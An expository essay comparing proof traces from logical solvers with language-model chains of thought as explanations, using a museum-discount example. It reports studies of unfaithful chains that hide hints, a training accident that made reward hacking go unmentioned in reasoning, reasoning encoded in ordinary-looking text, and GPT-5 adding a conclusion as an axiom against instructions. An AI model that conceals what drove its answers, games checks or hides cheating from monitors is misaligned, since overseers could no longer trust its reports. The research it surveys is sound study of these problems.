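Readers differ in what they can fill in for themselves. In *Explaining Modal Logic Proofs*, Felty and Hager (1988) present one proof at two levels of detail. The proof concerns a queen's two advisors, each of whom can see whether the other has a white dot on her forehead but can't see her own. Both know that at least one of them has a dot. The second advisor also knows that the first can't tell whether her own forehead has a dot. The second concludes that she has a dot herself, because if she had none, the first would have seen this and known that the only dot was her own.

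The shorter explanation assumes that the reader knows the rules for reasoning about knowledge, such as the rule that anything an advisor knows is true. The longer one follows the advisors through each situation they have to consider. Felty and Hager's program keeps the whole formal proof, so it can produce both explanations and give a confused reader the steps that the shorter one omits.

The same approach would work at the museum. The screen could show a short explanation and let the reader open the rest:

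```
Ana gets in free as a student, since no suspension was found.
    [+] Rules used             R1; R3, which allows exceptions
    [+] Meaning of "student"   enrolled at a university
    [+] Suspension search      complete; this museum's records only
    [+] Other grounds          not checked; R2 was not tried
```

Most visitors will never open these lines, so the first sentence has to include anything that could easily reverse the answer. If the search for a suspension had stopped at its ten-step limit, the warning would belong in that sentence.

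## How chain-of-thought explanations compare

A renderer starts from an existing proof, but a large language model usually has no separate record to work from when it explains an answer. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains, often thousands of tokens, mainly by rewarding them for good answers.

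To choose each token, the model passes the question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers. The layers calculate lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. If the model writes that there are 24 ways to seat three guests, later tokens can depend on that 24. A chain can therefore work like scratch paper, with each step helping to cause the answer. But the activations also carry information straight from the question to the answer, and the model doesn't have to write that information down.

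A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate process after the model answers. One common type, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input, such as a word or a visitor's age, contributed to the answer. The method LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula that predicts those answers from the parts that remain. Other methods calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each part. These scores can be badly wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones and found that some methods still highlighted much the same parts of an image. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) built a classifier that relied on race for real cases but switched to a harmless feature when it detected altered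 copies like LIME's, which led LIME to attribute the classifier's decisions to the harmless feature.

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it could have produced that answer. Researchers have three main ways to find out whether it did.

| Test | What it measures | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint in the question | Whether the chain mentions something that changed the answer | 1: the record includes everything used |
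| Cut or corrupt the chain | Whether the answer depends on the written steps | 2: the recorded steps produced the conclusion |
| Probe the activations | Whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished the steps | 2: the recorded steps produced the conclusion |

### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues altered prompts to favour a particular answer, for instance by putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

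Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the chain discloses that the answer depends on the hint.

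The experiment ran 41,832 times on 498 questions and produced 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these influenced cases with a disclosure. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference; for example, two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

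These rates come from a single judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether each chain's conclusion depended on the hint. Young scored the same cases with a second classifier. It searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", counted any match as a disclosure, and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint tells the model | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second classifier |
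|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor hint, probably because a chain can mention the professor and then give other reasons for the answer. A phrase search counts that as a disclosure, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier (68.3%) and first with the second classifier (98.9%).

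Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The percentages are therefore poor measures of how faithful a model is in general. Still, Seed-1.6-Flash ranked last under both classifiers, and both found many chains that omitted a hint that had changed the answer.

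A hint counts only if adding it changed the answer, so the design avoids the problem with deleting Ana's student record, where she kept the discount because she also qualified through her residence and age. But the test can't detect when a model silently relies on a hint that matches the answer it would have given anyway. Models may also treat helpful hints differently from harmful ones. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

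### What the user sees

Many reasoning models keep the chain of thought separate from the answer, and a user may read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the chain of thought and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of cases |
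|---|---|
| Chain and answer text | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Answer text only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme. Its chains contained such words in 93% of 819 cases, but its answer texts never did. Keywords are a crude test, because the list includes ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which a long chain is likely to contain by chance. But chance doesn't obviously explain all of such a large gap, especially for hints about a leaked answer key, where the keywords include "stolen" and "unauthorized".

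Like the rendering of a proof trace, the model's answer text is the version shown to the reader. In these cases its content differs from the record's, so premise 4, that the two have the same content, is false.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

A chain that mentions every influence could still have been written to justify an answer the model already had. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested for this by cutting chains short, paraphrasing them or inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. If corrupting a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. In these tests, reliance on the chain varied widely between tasks.

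Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer at once. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the effect of that sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The sentence with the largest increase in confidence is called the "commitment boundary". Confidence usually jumped there instead of rising gradually. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains on a set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came well before the end of most chains, after 13–23% of the text for Google's Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task.

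They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for competition mathematics problems and made the model answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes up to the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly matter, which is good evidence for premise 2 up to the boundary. The later steps can also affect the answer, since corrupting half of the numbers in them changed it in 28% of cases. Scalena and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in calling the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. The two conditions were also uneven, because a model given corrupted later steps could still rely on the original early ones, while a model given corrupted early steps had no later steps to use.

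Many of the later sentences express doubt or recheck the answer, so a reader would naturally take them for real deliberation. Cutting them leaves the answer unchanged, but so would cutting a genuine check that found no mistake. Likewise, the museum's search for a suspension matters even when it finds nothing. To tell a real check from an empty one, researchers would have to plant a mistake before the boundary, let the model continue freely, and see whether it corrects the mistake.

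The experiment also left out problems that the model could solve without a chain and problems where the chain added little confidence. A chain is most likely to be a rationalisation in these cases, so the results probably overstate how influential chains are across all questions.

### Probing internal states

Cutting a chain at every sentence is slow because the model must produce a new answer each time. A probe is a small program trained to read a property directly from a model's activations. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise whether a model had no answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. Stopping the model when a probe detected a final answer shortened chains by up to 55%, with little loss of accuracy. The probes worked on kinds of problem that were not in their training data, although they sometimes stopped the model too early.

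*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting unfaithful chains from a model's activations. The method estimates which words each internal state makes the model more likely to write later. It then compares these estimates between faithful and unfaithful chains about the same question, and trains a classifier on how the differences develop through the layers and along the chain.

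They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a method's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives 50%. Across five sets of questions, their method averaged 74.9% on a Qwen model and 73.7% on a Llama model, while the best earlier methods scored 65.5% and 64.4%. A language model that judged the Qwen chains by reading them averaged only 57.5%, which suggests that unfaithful chains often look much like faithful ones. The new method still makes about one mistake in four. It also learns from labeled chains, so it can reproduce errors in the labels.

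Another way to examine premise 2 is to ask whether each step depends on the earlier steps that appear to support it. For each step Aᵢ, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, find a support σ(Aᵢ), a minimal set of earlier steps from which Aᵢ follows, given the question q. This is close to a minimal justification. They then measure how much the other earlier steps help to predict Aᵢ once the support is known:

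I(Aᵢ ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ))

This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is zero if the other steps add no information. Its sum over every step and the final answer is the unfaithful dependence, D₁. The total dependence, D, is the same sum calculated with all the earlier steps and without fixing the support. The score D₁/D is the unfaithful share of the total dependence.

Suppose a model guesses early in its chain of thought that an answer is 144 and later writes "6 × 24 = 144". The earlier results 6 and 24 support that line. If the early guess makes the model more likely to write 144 even when it has both results, the unfaithful share rises.

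Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but that its link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the chain is faithful. A step can have more than one minimal support, as Ana's discount does, and a model that relied on one the researchers didn't choose would look unfaithful by their measure. The measure also doesn't count direct reliance on a hint planted in the question, because every term takes the question as given.

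### Google's training accident

Training can unintentionally make a chain of thought less faithful. Reinforcement learning often produces reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally covered a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

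To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

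If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, undisclosed hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while disclosed ones fell by about a tenth. The penalty did much more to hide shortcuts than to prevent them. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

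Anthropic, like Google, has trained against chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents and warns that later models could inherit obscured reasoning if developers use the affected models' chains to start their training. It also notes that the claims in Anthropic's risk report do not rely much on being able to monitor chains.

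A penalty can have this effect even if it isn't aimed at mentions of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned to cheat, but its chains described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is probably because the earlier model wrote chains of that kind, so keeping the same style of reasoning reduced the penalty even though the solution had changed.

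Learned components in theorem provers don't create the same danger. The network that picks Vampire's next clause affects which proof the prover finds, but separate code carries out and records each inference, so training the network can't make Vampire list a step it didn't take. A language model uses the same network to reason and to write down its reasoning, so training that changes one can change the other.

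### How informative is an unfaithful chain?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain can be informative even if it is unfaithful. Young considers the comparison of chains and answer texts to be evidence for this view, since about 88% of chains contained words related to the hint, compared with about 33% of answer texts. Someone watching for the use of stolen answer keys doesn't need a full account of how each answer came about, as long as the chains mention the key often enough for them to notice.

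The hint tests may also exaggerate how much a model can leave unwritten. A hint that names an option is easy to use, because the model only has to repeat it. But a model has a limited number of layers to work with before each token. If a problem needs more dependent steps in a row than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down some intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks, at least part of the chain would be necessary for the answer. The experiments with corrupted numbers fit this argument, because the early steps in hard mathematics problems made a large difference.

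*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chains contain information that other models can use by giving weaker models chains written by stronger ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one of the weaker models solved 15.6% by itself, while the stronger models solved 70% or more. With a complete chain, the weaker models scored on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger model on those problems.

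Part of this success came from copying the stated answer. When the weaker models had to answer immediately from a partial chain, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% came before that point, so the steps themselves seem to have helped. The weaker models may have reached some of those answers on their own, since several solved more than a third of the problems without help.

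A chain of thought can help another model without having caused the first model's answer. The sixteen proofs stored in the museum's table would help a clerk understand the rules, even though the table never uses the proofs. The experiment is therefore evidence that chains are informative, but not that they are faithful.

The argument from difficulty has limits too. A model might write an intermediate result in a form that people can't recognise. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary. New designs could also let models take more steps internally, so that fewer tasks would force them to write those steps down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the sequential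 thinking of most reasoning models.

### Chains and proofs side by side

The four premises apply to chains of thought as well as to proof traces, but they fail for different reasons.

| Premise | Chain of thought | Proof trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trace records everything the system used | Often false: chains omit hints that changed the answer, and some of the work takes place only in the activations | True of simple engines that log every rule and fact; false when a stored table or built-in routine does work that the trace omits |
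| 2. The recorded steps produced the conclusion | Varies with the task; early steps often drive the answer, while many later ones follow it | True when the engine records its steps as it works; false when a program looks up, rebuilds or shortens the proof |
| 3. What was left out made no difference | Uncertain: the order of the options or a chance choice of words can change the answer | Usually true in ordinary deduction if the engine has time to finish; often false for default conclusions and searches with tight limits |
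| 4. The version shown has the same content as the record | Often false when the user sees only the answer text | Depends on the rendering, which a reader can compare with the formal proof |

One of the six hints in Young's experiment is an example for premise 3. It added no words to the question but moved the target answer to the top of the list. The model switched to that answer in 186 of about 6,000 runs, or 3%, although some of these changes may have been chance variation between runs. Moving the options resembles swapping two rules in the museum's file. But in ordinary deduction, that swap changed only the proof of Ana's discount, while moving the options can change a model's answer from right to wrong.

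Researchers can use a log of the run to find exactly which step a proof trace omits. Nobody can yet read a large language model's reasoning from a log in this way, so researchers infer what drives its answers by testing it on thousands of altered questions. Their results depend partly on who or what judges the chains of thought.

The two kinds of explanation also differ in what the reader learns when they are unfaithful, and this matters more than how often they are faithful. Suppose the museum asks a language model whether Ben should get a discount, and mentions that the director thinks he should. Ben is 40, lives locally and is not a student. The model answers yes and writes that residents support the museum through their taxes and therefore qualify for the resident discount. The model answered yes because of the director's opinion, so the chain is unfaithful. It is also a bad argument,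 because the museum's resident discount is only for people under 25. So the clerk learns neither why the model said yes nor any good reason to let Ben pay less.

The museum's table of sixteen answers also gave an unfaithful explanation of Ana's discount, but the printed proof was valid and the clerk could confirm its premises. The conclusion of a valid proof is true if its premises are true, however the system found the proof. For a conclusion such as free entry, which depends on finding no suspension, the clerk would also need to know that the search was thorough.

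A chain of thought can have the same strength if it is a valid argument, because a correct derivation proves its result even if the model guessed the answer first. But ordinary prose has no fixed rules of inference, and a person or another program has to check its steps. Readers who can't check them often trust the answer because the model appears to have reached it by careful reasoning. That trust is justified only if the chain is faithful. If the steps did not lead the model to its answer and nobody has confirmed that they are valid, the chain gives the reader no reason to believe the answer.

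## Language models combined with logical solvers

Many researchers have combined language models with logical solvers (inference engines, theorem provers or constraint solvers). The language model translates a question into logic, the solver derives the answer, and the system presents the solver's trace as the explanation. The language model is needed because a solver can't interpret ordinary text, such as a museum's notice or a visitor's question. The solver handles the derivation because it takes only steps that its rules allow, whereas a language model may reason badly about what it reads.

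### From a question to a proof

*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a typical pipeline:

1. A language model translates the problem and the question into formulas.
2. A solver derives an answer from the formulas.
3. Another program, which may also be a language model, puts the answer into ordinary language.

According to *Logic-LM*, using a logical solver to derive the answer guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition mixes the question of whether the formulas match the original problem with the question of whether the trace shows how the solver reached its answer. If the language model mistranslates the problem, the trace can still accurately record how the solver got from the formulas to the answer.

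Suppose a notice at the museum reads "Only members get into the evening concert free." Ana is a member, and a clerk asks the system whether she gets in free.

| Translation | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | free_concert(X) → member(X) | Unknown |
| Reversed | member(X) → free_concert(X) | Yes |

The correct formula means that everyone who gets in free is a member. Members may also have to book, so Ana's membership doesn't prove that she gets in free. The reversed formula means that every member gets in free, so the solver can prove in one step that Ana does. The proof is valid, but its premise is not the museum's actual rule.

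A clerk who compared the trace with the notice could find the mistake, but the last stage of the pipeline might hide it. A language model that has seen the notice could write, "Only members get in free, and Ana is a member, so she gets in free." This sentence restores the museum's wording and removes the evidence that the solver used a different rule.

A translation can also leave out something that people take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. If the translation states only that Ana read *Emma*, a solver can't apply this rule, because it also needs the facts that Ana is a person and *Emma* is a book. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect the result, and describes systems that translate a problem several times and choose the most common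 answer. This helps with occasional errors, but not if the model nearly always mistranslates the word "only".

Even correct translations of the same problem can lead to different traces. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) replaces formulas with logically equivalent ones so that a theorem prover derives the same conclusion in different ways. The language model's choice between equivalent formulas can therefore determine which proof the reader sees, much as the order of the museum's rules did.

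Some combined systems show no trace. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) calls the solver's reasoning in these systems "deterministic and invisible", because the solver returns only whether the statement is true.

### Faithful by construction

Researchers have claimed that designs like these automatically make explanations faithful, but they have meant different things by "faithful". In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) call a chain of reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if it reflects the model's own beliefs. They count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers yes when asked whether it is true.

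Entailer starts from each possible answer and has a language model write premises that might entail it. The model then scores its confidence in each premise and in the step from the premises to the answer. The score of a one-step proof is the product of these:

proof score = s(p₁) × … × s(pₙ) × s(step)

In one example, the model has low confidence about whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high confidence that armour is metal and that metals conduct electricity. If it scored these two premises 0.98 and 0.97 and the inference step 0.99, the proof would score 0.94.

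Entailer chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof, so the proofs determine the answer. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that could use the model's direct answer when the model was more confident in it. They acknowledge that this version does not guarantee that the proofs determine the answer. In 16.8% of cases on one set of questions and 14.2% on another, it chose an answer other than the one with the best proof.

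Entailer uses the same network to write and score every proof step, without a logical solver. Human judges thought the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70% of its proofs. In one of the bad proofs, the conclusion is that cooking requires a fire, and the premises are that cooking requires heat and that fire can heat things.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a language model writes a chain of reasoning in a symbolic language, and a separate solver or ordinary code interpreter runs it to get the answer. An early version of the paper called the method "faithful-by-construction". This is accurate for the second step, because running the chain produces the answer, but it does not cover how the model came to write the chain. The model might have guessed an answer first and written the chain to fit it.

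In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) make a more careful claim about REFLEX, which adds a constraint solver to Entailer's language model. When asked separately whether giraffes and spiders give live birth, the model answered yes to both, with more confidence for spiders. REFLEX has the model generate related statements, such as that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal, along with rules connecting them. The penalty for overriding a statement or rule increases with the model's confidence in it. The solver finds the combination of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, and in this case it labels the claim about spiders false.

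Across three sets of questions, the system's beliefs went from satisfying 86–88% of the applicable rules to satisfying 96–97%, while the accuracy of its answers hardly changed. Kassner and colleagues say the final network of statements faithfully explains the prediction of "the overall system", but they explicitly make no claim about how the language model inside it reasons.

That limit is appropriate, but the explanation also leaves out some of what the solver did. REFLEX discards any rule that conflicts with the final labels. The answer may depend on how small the penalty was for overriding that rule, just as Cyc's answer about Fred's language depended on the arguments it rejected. A fuller explanation would list the overridden rules and statements with the largest penalties. It couldn't list everything, because REFLEX considers more than 350 statements per question on average.

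### Do language models cheat when they translate?

Early systems often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't read, which made the failure easy to detect. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* reports that the language model Vicuna-13B wrote readable formulas for only 17% of the problems in one set. Newer models rarely make this error, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that a solver can't detect.

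A model that can't prove a conclusion might add a convenient premise or change a translation until the proof works. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call this gaming if the error allows a proof that an accurate translation would not. The definition depends on the effect of the error, so they don't need to show that the model intended to cheat.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model translates the premises into axioms for the proof checker Lean and tries to prove or disprove the conclusion from them. If Lean rejects the code, the model receives the error message and can try again. They ran each of four conditions three times.

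| Condition | The model's task | Share of "true" and "false" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Translate the problem, look for a proof and answer "true", "false" or "uncertain" | 94–98% |
| Directed | Prove a specified answer or report failure | 88–100% |
| Nudged | The same, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough | 86–96% |
| Two-stage | Translate the problem first, then look for a proof without changing the translation | 70–91% |

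In the first three conditions, the models wrote the translation and the proof together. Lean accepted 87–99% of the code, but the models seldom forced a proof. They answered "uncertain" in 27–43% of baseline cases and reported failure in 40–76% of directed and nudged cases.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked the translations behind 124 wrong answers in these conditions and rated 95 of them accurate. It rated the translation inaccurate for 35% of the wrong answers in the nudged condition (17 cases) and 16% in the other two combined (12 cases). This suggests that the hint had some effect, but the counts are small.

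In the directed and nudged conditions, the model also had to try to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If it succeeded both times, either its translations disagreed or the problem was faulty. After Kim and colleagues removed faulty FOLIO problems, both proofs succeeded on at most four FOLIO problems for either model in either condition. Both succeeded on 3 to 11 Multi-LogiEval problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous. Kim and colleagues concluded that neither model was systematically gaming the task.

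Separating the two stages, which is meant to stop the model from adjusting the translation to suit the proof, changed where the errors occurred. GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts, although it was instructed not to change them. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed further, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the code from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were in the original translation, which can't be checked this way because there is no earlier version to compare.

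In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule connecting medals won in a place with medals won at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately but couldn't complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It then still answered "uncertain" and described the axiom as illegitimate.

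DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model had written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted the proof, and the answer, "true", was correct, but the proof skipped the only inference the problem required. The judge model didn't detect this.

The study is better evidence that these models rarely force proofs than that their translations are accurate. Kim and colleagues looked mainly for wrong answers, proofs in both directions and changes between stages, and a mistranslation that leads to the right answer may show none of these signs. They also checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that the judge had missed six subtle errors.

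The two-stage design may have made GPT-5 more likely to invent axioms, because it could not go back and correct a bad translation. The models were also less consistent in this condition, giving the same answer in all three runs for only 61–72% of problems. In one case, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

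### Using logic to check written reasoning

A solver can also check a chain of thought after the model has written it. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into Prolog, then tests whether everything established so far could be true while the next claim is false. If so, the claim doesn't follow, and the system can show the user a counterexample.

A step may appear to fail because the translation is wrong, so SymDiag translates each step in two ways and compares the results. The failure rate was 46.6% before this comparison and 18.6% after several rounds of corrections, so a checker that used only the first translation would often have mistaken translation errors for errors in the model's reasoning. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also allows for translation errors, by relaxing the logic and looking for where the chain of reasoning breaks.

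Cui and colleagues say that SymDiag detects unfaithful reasoning, but they label a chain of reasoning faithful if its answer is correct and it has no identifiable defect. SymDiag therefore tests whether an argument is good, which is useful, but not whether the argument produced the answer. If a model guesses correctly and then writes a flawless argument, that argument counts as faithful, while mistaken reasoning that led the model to a wrong answer counts as unfaithful.

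In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues studied the second question more directly. They trained small language models to write their reasoning as a graph of numbers and operations that a program can execute. In some experiments, the model also stated its own answer, which the researchers could compare with the graph's result.

One set of problems redefined the operations in familiar school arithmetic. For example, a + b might mean the ordinary sum minus 2, so 3 + 4 equals 5. Qwen3-4B wrote graphs that gave the correct result 44.3% of the time. Its stated answers were correct only 0.2% of the time, and 42% of them matched the answers to the original problems, which the model had apparently memorised.

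Whether such a graph is a faithful explanation depends on which answer the system reports. The graph produced the answer if the system reports the result of running it. But if the system reports the model's own answer, the graph may have played no part in producing it, and a reader can't tell whether it did by checking the graph.

Senatorov and colleagues also used a test from *Breaking the Chain* (2026) that edits the graph and checks whether the stated answer changes to match. After training that rewarded agreement between the graph and the answer, the answer matched the graph both before and after the edit in 40–52% of cases on three sets of problems, and in none on the problems with redefined operations.

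### Machine-checked mathematics

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always remain smooth. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

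A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem holds. Mistranslation is also less likely than in the logic problems, where the model writes its own axioms. Mathematicians can build a formal statement from shared definitions, and Lean can list every axiom the proof uses. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to check the proof line by line.

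But the Lean proof doesn't show how the agents found the solution. GPT-6 Astra wrote it after the agents had finished, and it omits their failed attempts and whatever suggested the method. It explains why Lean accepts the theorem, just as the Metis proof explained why Isabelle accepted a result that another prover had found first.

The difference matters because of a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. They made a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says it launched its agents after hearing rumours on September 1 that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved.

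Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to these Codex sessions or had trained on them. Buckmaster says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer a second question about training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies its researchers or agents accessed the mathematicians' private data. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Popular AI found no evidence proving that the private work had trained the model that produced OpenAI's proof.

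Buckmaster and Alpöge have published Lean proofs too, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Checking both sides' proofs can establish that their theorems hold. Comparing the proofs might reveal a shared method, but one group could have learned it from the other, both could have drawn on the same earlier work, or the similarity could be a coincidence. An investigator would need dated prompts, logs of the agents' work and records of the training data to find out which.

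OpenAI says the rumours helped prompt it to start the search. This is a form of search control, but the proof contains no trace of it, and the Lean file would be just as valid if OpenAI had never heard the rumours.

### Where the trace begins

The trace of a combined system explains how the solver got from the formulas to the answer, but not why the language model wrote those formulas, even though that choice may have determined the answer.

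Suppose a clerk asks such a system whether Ben, the 40-year-old resident, gets a discount, and mentions that the director thinks he should. The remark leads the model to leave the age limit out of the rule for young residents:

discount(X) ← resident(X)

The solver proves that Ben gets a discount. Its trace accurately records the proof, and the director doesn't appear in it. The trace is still more useful than a chain of thought that justifies the discount with a vague argument about taxes. The clerk can see which rule the solver used, compare it with the price list and find the missing condition, even without learning why the model left it out.

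The museum could reduce the risk by having people write and check the rules once, so that the model translates only the facts about each visitor. If the model must also translate the rules, an auditor could run the translation several times with the director's remark and several times without it, then use a solver to test whether the resulting formulas are logically equivalent. If the age limit regularly disappears when the remark is included, the remark is influencing the answer in a way that no proof trace would show.
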